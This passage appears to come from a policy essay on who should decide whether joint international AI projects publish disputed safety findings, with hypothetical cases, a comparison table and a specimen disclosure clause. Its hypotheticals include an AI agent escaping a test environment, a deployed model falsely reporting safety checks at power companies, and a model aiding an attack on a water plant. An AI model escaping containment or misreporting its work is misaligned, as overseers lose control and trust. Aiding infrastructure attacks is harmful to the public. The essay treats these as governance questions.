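The American government later moved much of the scrutiny to an earlier stage. Epstein describes a 2013 framework under which certain H5N1 proposals had to meet seven criteria to receive funding, including an expectation that the researchers would share their results widely. Officials above the funding agency reviewed the proposals, partly to reduce conflicts of interest. Early review resembles the Centre for Future Generations' plan to assign programmes to security tiers, and both require judging research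 before its results are known. A group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka argued in 2014 that results are often unexpected, which makes risks and benefits hard to assess in advance. Some disputes will therefore still arise over finished papers.

### Four invented findings

Suppose researchers train a model to admit when it does not know an answer, and find that the same method cuts training costs by 40%.

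MAGIC would have to vet the paper before even scientists in member countries could see it. Hausenloy and colleagues name no reviewers and set no deadline, so if nobody acted, the paper would stay inside the laboratory. The leadership of the European CERN for AI would decide indirectly, through the security tier. If the work belonged to a lower-tier programme and nobody intervened, a partner university could probably publish it. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that a panel of independent experts could follow each programme throughout its life. The panel might well notice the saving, but it would only advise the Director of Research, who would also appoint it.

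The bridge-power project might share the method with its members, but Abecassis and colleagues do not say who could publish it or what would happen if nobody decided. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the United States could publish it with its own votes, but the treaty does not specify what happens if nobody calls a vote. The AI Safety Project would publicise the method because it is relevant to safety, and the proposal names no body that could object. MIRI's Research Controls division would probably restrict it, since cheaper training is one of its restricted subjects. The draft does not specify whether the researchers would have to wait for the division to classify the method.

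Suppose a test shows that a model can help untrained people take control of a simulated water plant in four out of ten attempts.

MAGIC's vetting rule might apply if the testers wrote this result up as research, but the text doesn't specify whether the rule covers the result alone. CERN for AI's leadership could publish the result in a safety assessment, in as much detail as it chose. If the leadership did nothing, the result would probably stay in the upper tier. The result would have some formal importance in Forethought's project, because under the draft treaty a model counts as safe only if it cannot help rogue actors carry out catastrophic plans. Members would presumably want to see the test before their two-thirds vote on deployment, but the draft does not entitle them to see it. Publication would again need only a simple majority.

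The bridge-power memo lets the founders choose how to release a model but doesn't address publishing a test that might influence their choice. The AI Safety Project's rule may not cover a single model's score. Under MIRI's draft, governments might receive only a summary. The public would see the details only if the Director-General published them, and an attack on a water plant would probably not be grave enough for that.

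The next finding is an incident in which an AI agent escapes from a test environment through a remote connection that the host country's intelligence service had secretly installed.

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to be in a geopolitically neutral place and give Singapore as an example, partly because of its strong relations with both the United States and China. But a host that is neutral between those two countries might still favor its own spies. The proposal does not say who would decide whether to disclose the incident, or what would happen if nobody decided. At CERN for AI, the Mission Alignment Board could describe the escape in the public part of an audit, which management could not influence. However, the host would have a representative on the political board that appoints the first auditors and approves their successors. If the auditors ignored the escape, the leadership would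 probably decide whether to disclose it, and the blueprint sets no default for that decision.

In Forethought's project, the outcome would depend on which country the scandal involved. The United States could use its majority to keep an American scandal quiet, or to publish an account of a German one over German objections. The draft does not settle what happens if nobody calls a vote, and the bridge-power memo does not settle the question either way. The AI Safety Project might publicise the technical lesson without naming the host, but its rule does not clearly require this. Under MIRI's draft, another government could file a complaint and demand an explanation, but nobody would have to inform the public.

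Finally, suppose that a model already in use at several power companies reports safety checks that it never carried out.

This finding is the most urgent for outsiders, because they are relying on the model now. MAGIC would verify its products before release, but it has no rule about warning users of faults it discovers later. Its vetting rule covers research at MAGIC, so a power company that detected the deception itself could arguably publish, while MAGIC's own scientists would have to wait for approval. At CERN for AI, the Director of Security and the Scaling and Deployment Board would jointly ensure that the institution followed its safety framework, so they might push to withdraw the model. The leadership would probably still decide what to tell the public, and no default rule would apply if it said nothing.

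In Forethought's project, the leader of one founding country might be able to use the kill switches to stop the model before winning a vote to tell the public why. The proposal sets no default for whether to tell the public. The bridge-power memo doesn't address the question, although companies that licensed the model could demand a right to warnings in their contracts. The AI Safety Project's rule fits well if the deception reveals a general problem, but the rule doesn't specify who decides whether it does. MIRI's draft would let outside researchers publish without permission, because detecting deception is not a restricted subject.

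Under several of these plans, a fact could be public or secret depending on who discovered it. Staff would discover many faults first but would usually be the least free to reveal them.

### The proposals compared

In the table, "none stated" means the proposal has no rule on release. An "implied" body is one whose general powers would probably cover a disputed finding.

| Proposal | Alignment research | Evaluation results | Incident reports | Audience | Default | Deciding body |
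|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues: MAGIC | Vetting before release | Vetting, if they count as research | None stated | Researchers outside MAGIC | Closed | Absent |
| Miotti: global compute cap | None stated | None stated | Warnings to authorities | Governments | None stated | Absent |
| ControlAI: GUARD, launch summary | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated | Absent |
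| Petropoulos and colleagues: CERN for AI | Mostly open; restricted in the upper tier | Optional public safety assessments | Mainly reports to authorities | Depends on the tier | Open unless security requires secrecy | Implied: leadership |
| EFAI | Open science, terms unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Absent |
| Abecassis and colleagues: bridge-power project | Optional sharing | Optional sharing, if they count as research | None stated | Members | None stated | Absent for findings |
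| Forethought: Intelsat for AGI | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated | Implied: members, by simple majority |
| Belfield: US-led partnership | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated | Implied: US government |
| Tan and colleagues: Airbus for AI | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated | Absent |
| AI Safety Project | Publication of safety-relevant insights | Unclear | Unclear | Everyone | Open | Absent |
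| MIRI: draft agreement | Free outside the restricted subjects | Summaries; details in extreme cases | None stated | Public for research, mainly governments for evaluations | Open for unrestricted research | Named: Research Controls division; Director-General for evaluations |
| Middle-power prevention agreement | Could adopt MIRI's controls | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated | Absent |

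Only MIRI's draft names bodies with explicit powers over particular findings. The draft's Research Controls division exists to restrict dangerous research, so it would have little reason to promote useful publications. The rules are weakest for incident reports, although an outside developer may need an incident report sooner than a research paper.

### States, managers or experts

Member states have a good claim to decide. They pay for the project, and their citizens would suffer if an attacker used a published method. In democracies, voters can also remove ministers who decide badly. But a government would often be judging its own conduct, as with the intelligence service's secret connection. The founders could bar a state from voting on its own incidents. This would not help with a bad test result if every member was using the model or earning money from it.

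The voting rule could matter more than the states' opinions, because one state can block a finding's release if the vote must be unanimous, and the largest investor may decide alone if votes are weighted. Petropoulos and colleagues want to keep governments out of daily operations, so they recommend the European Space Agency's structure, in which a council of states oversees strategy and a director-general runs operations.

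Under that division, disputes over individual papers would probably go to the project's managers, who know the work, can see across its secret compartments and could rule within days. However, they would often be deciding whether to reveal their own mistakes or a flaw in a product that brings in revenue. They could also punish the researchers who asked to publish. The American framework of 2013 addressed this kind of conflict by moving the review above the agency that wanted to fund the research. A joint project's managers should prepare the case for or against release, but someone else should decide.

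Independent experts have less to gain from secrecy. The bird flu review shows that they can weigh harm against benefit and change their minds when they get better evidence. Forethought's draft treaty already allows an expert committee to decide, if necessary, when AGI has arrived, so the treaty's members could give a similar committee authority over disputed findings. The serious objection is that experts lack accountability. If they released a method that helped somebody attack a hospital, governments would have to deal with the consequences, and voters could not remove the experts responsible.

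Petropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that outside advisers also need enough access to the project's information to give useful guidance. Secrecy need not prevent this, since the NSABB received a classified briefing before its second vote. Appointments are harder to get right. Petropoulos and colleagues would let members of the Mission Alignment Board propose their own successors, subject to the states' approval. This would protect the board from sudden political pressure, but it could also leave it to a small group of people who think alike.

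The best arrangement is probably to let experts decide first and let governments overrule them only openly and by a large majority. Ministers would then be responsible for the most serious decisions, but they could not block a finding's release by doing nothing. The United States might refuse to join a project on these terms, especially if it expected to hold most of the votes. The other founders could offer it the right to delay a release for a few weeks, which would be much less harmful than a permanent veto.

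### A specimen clause

The clause below makes publication the default, with two safeguards. Anyone who objects must identify particular details, so the project can publish the rest. If the experts miss their deadline, their chair has a week to rule before the project publishes the details.

The panel could release the evidence that the method for cutting training costs makes models more honest, but withhold the step that saves money. In the water plant case, it could publish that the model had failed a safety test and keep the attack instructions secret. The host country could not hide the intelligence service's connection just to avoid embarrassment. The power companies would receive a confidential warning immediately, without waiting for the panel. The numbers are examples, and founders could reasonably choose others.

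*Illustration only: disputed safety findings*

1. The project publishes every safety finding within 30 days. If its director or a member state objects to particular details, the project publishes the rest on time.
2. Seven independent experts, with access to the full record, rule on the objection within 30 days. Experts from a state involved in an incident do not take part.
3. The experts may withhold details only if these would help someone build a substantially more powerful system, carry out a serious attack or exploit an unrepaired weakness. The likely harm from release must also exceed the likely harm from secrecy. Embarrassment and lost revenue are not grounds for withholding.
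4. If the experts do not rule in time, their chair rules within seven days. If the chair does not rule, the project publishes the details.
5. The authors, the director or any member state may appeal within 14 days to three different experts, who decide within 30 days. If they do not decide, the first ruling stands.
6. Member states may overturn the final ruling within 14 days, by a public vote of two-thirds of them. Each state has one vote, and a state involved in an incident abstains. The details stay confidential until the periods for appealing and overturning have ended.
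7. A disclosure office immediately gives disputed or withheld details, in confidence, to any outside operator who needs them to prevent serious harm.
8. Within seven days of each final decision to withhold, the project publishes the kind of finding, the name of the objector, the ground for withholding and a date for review within one year.
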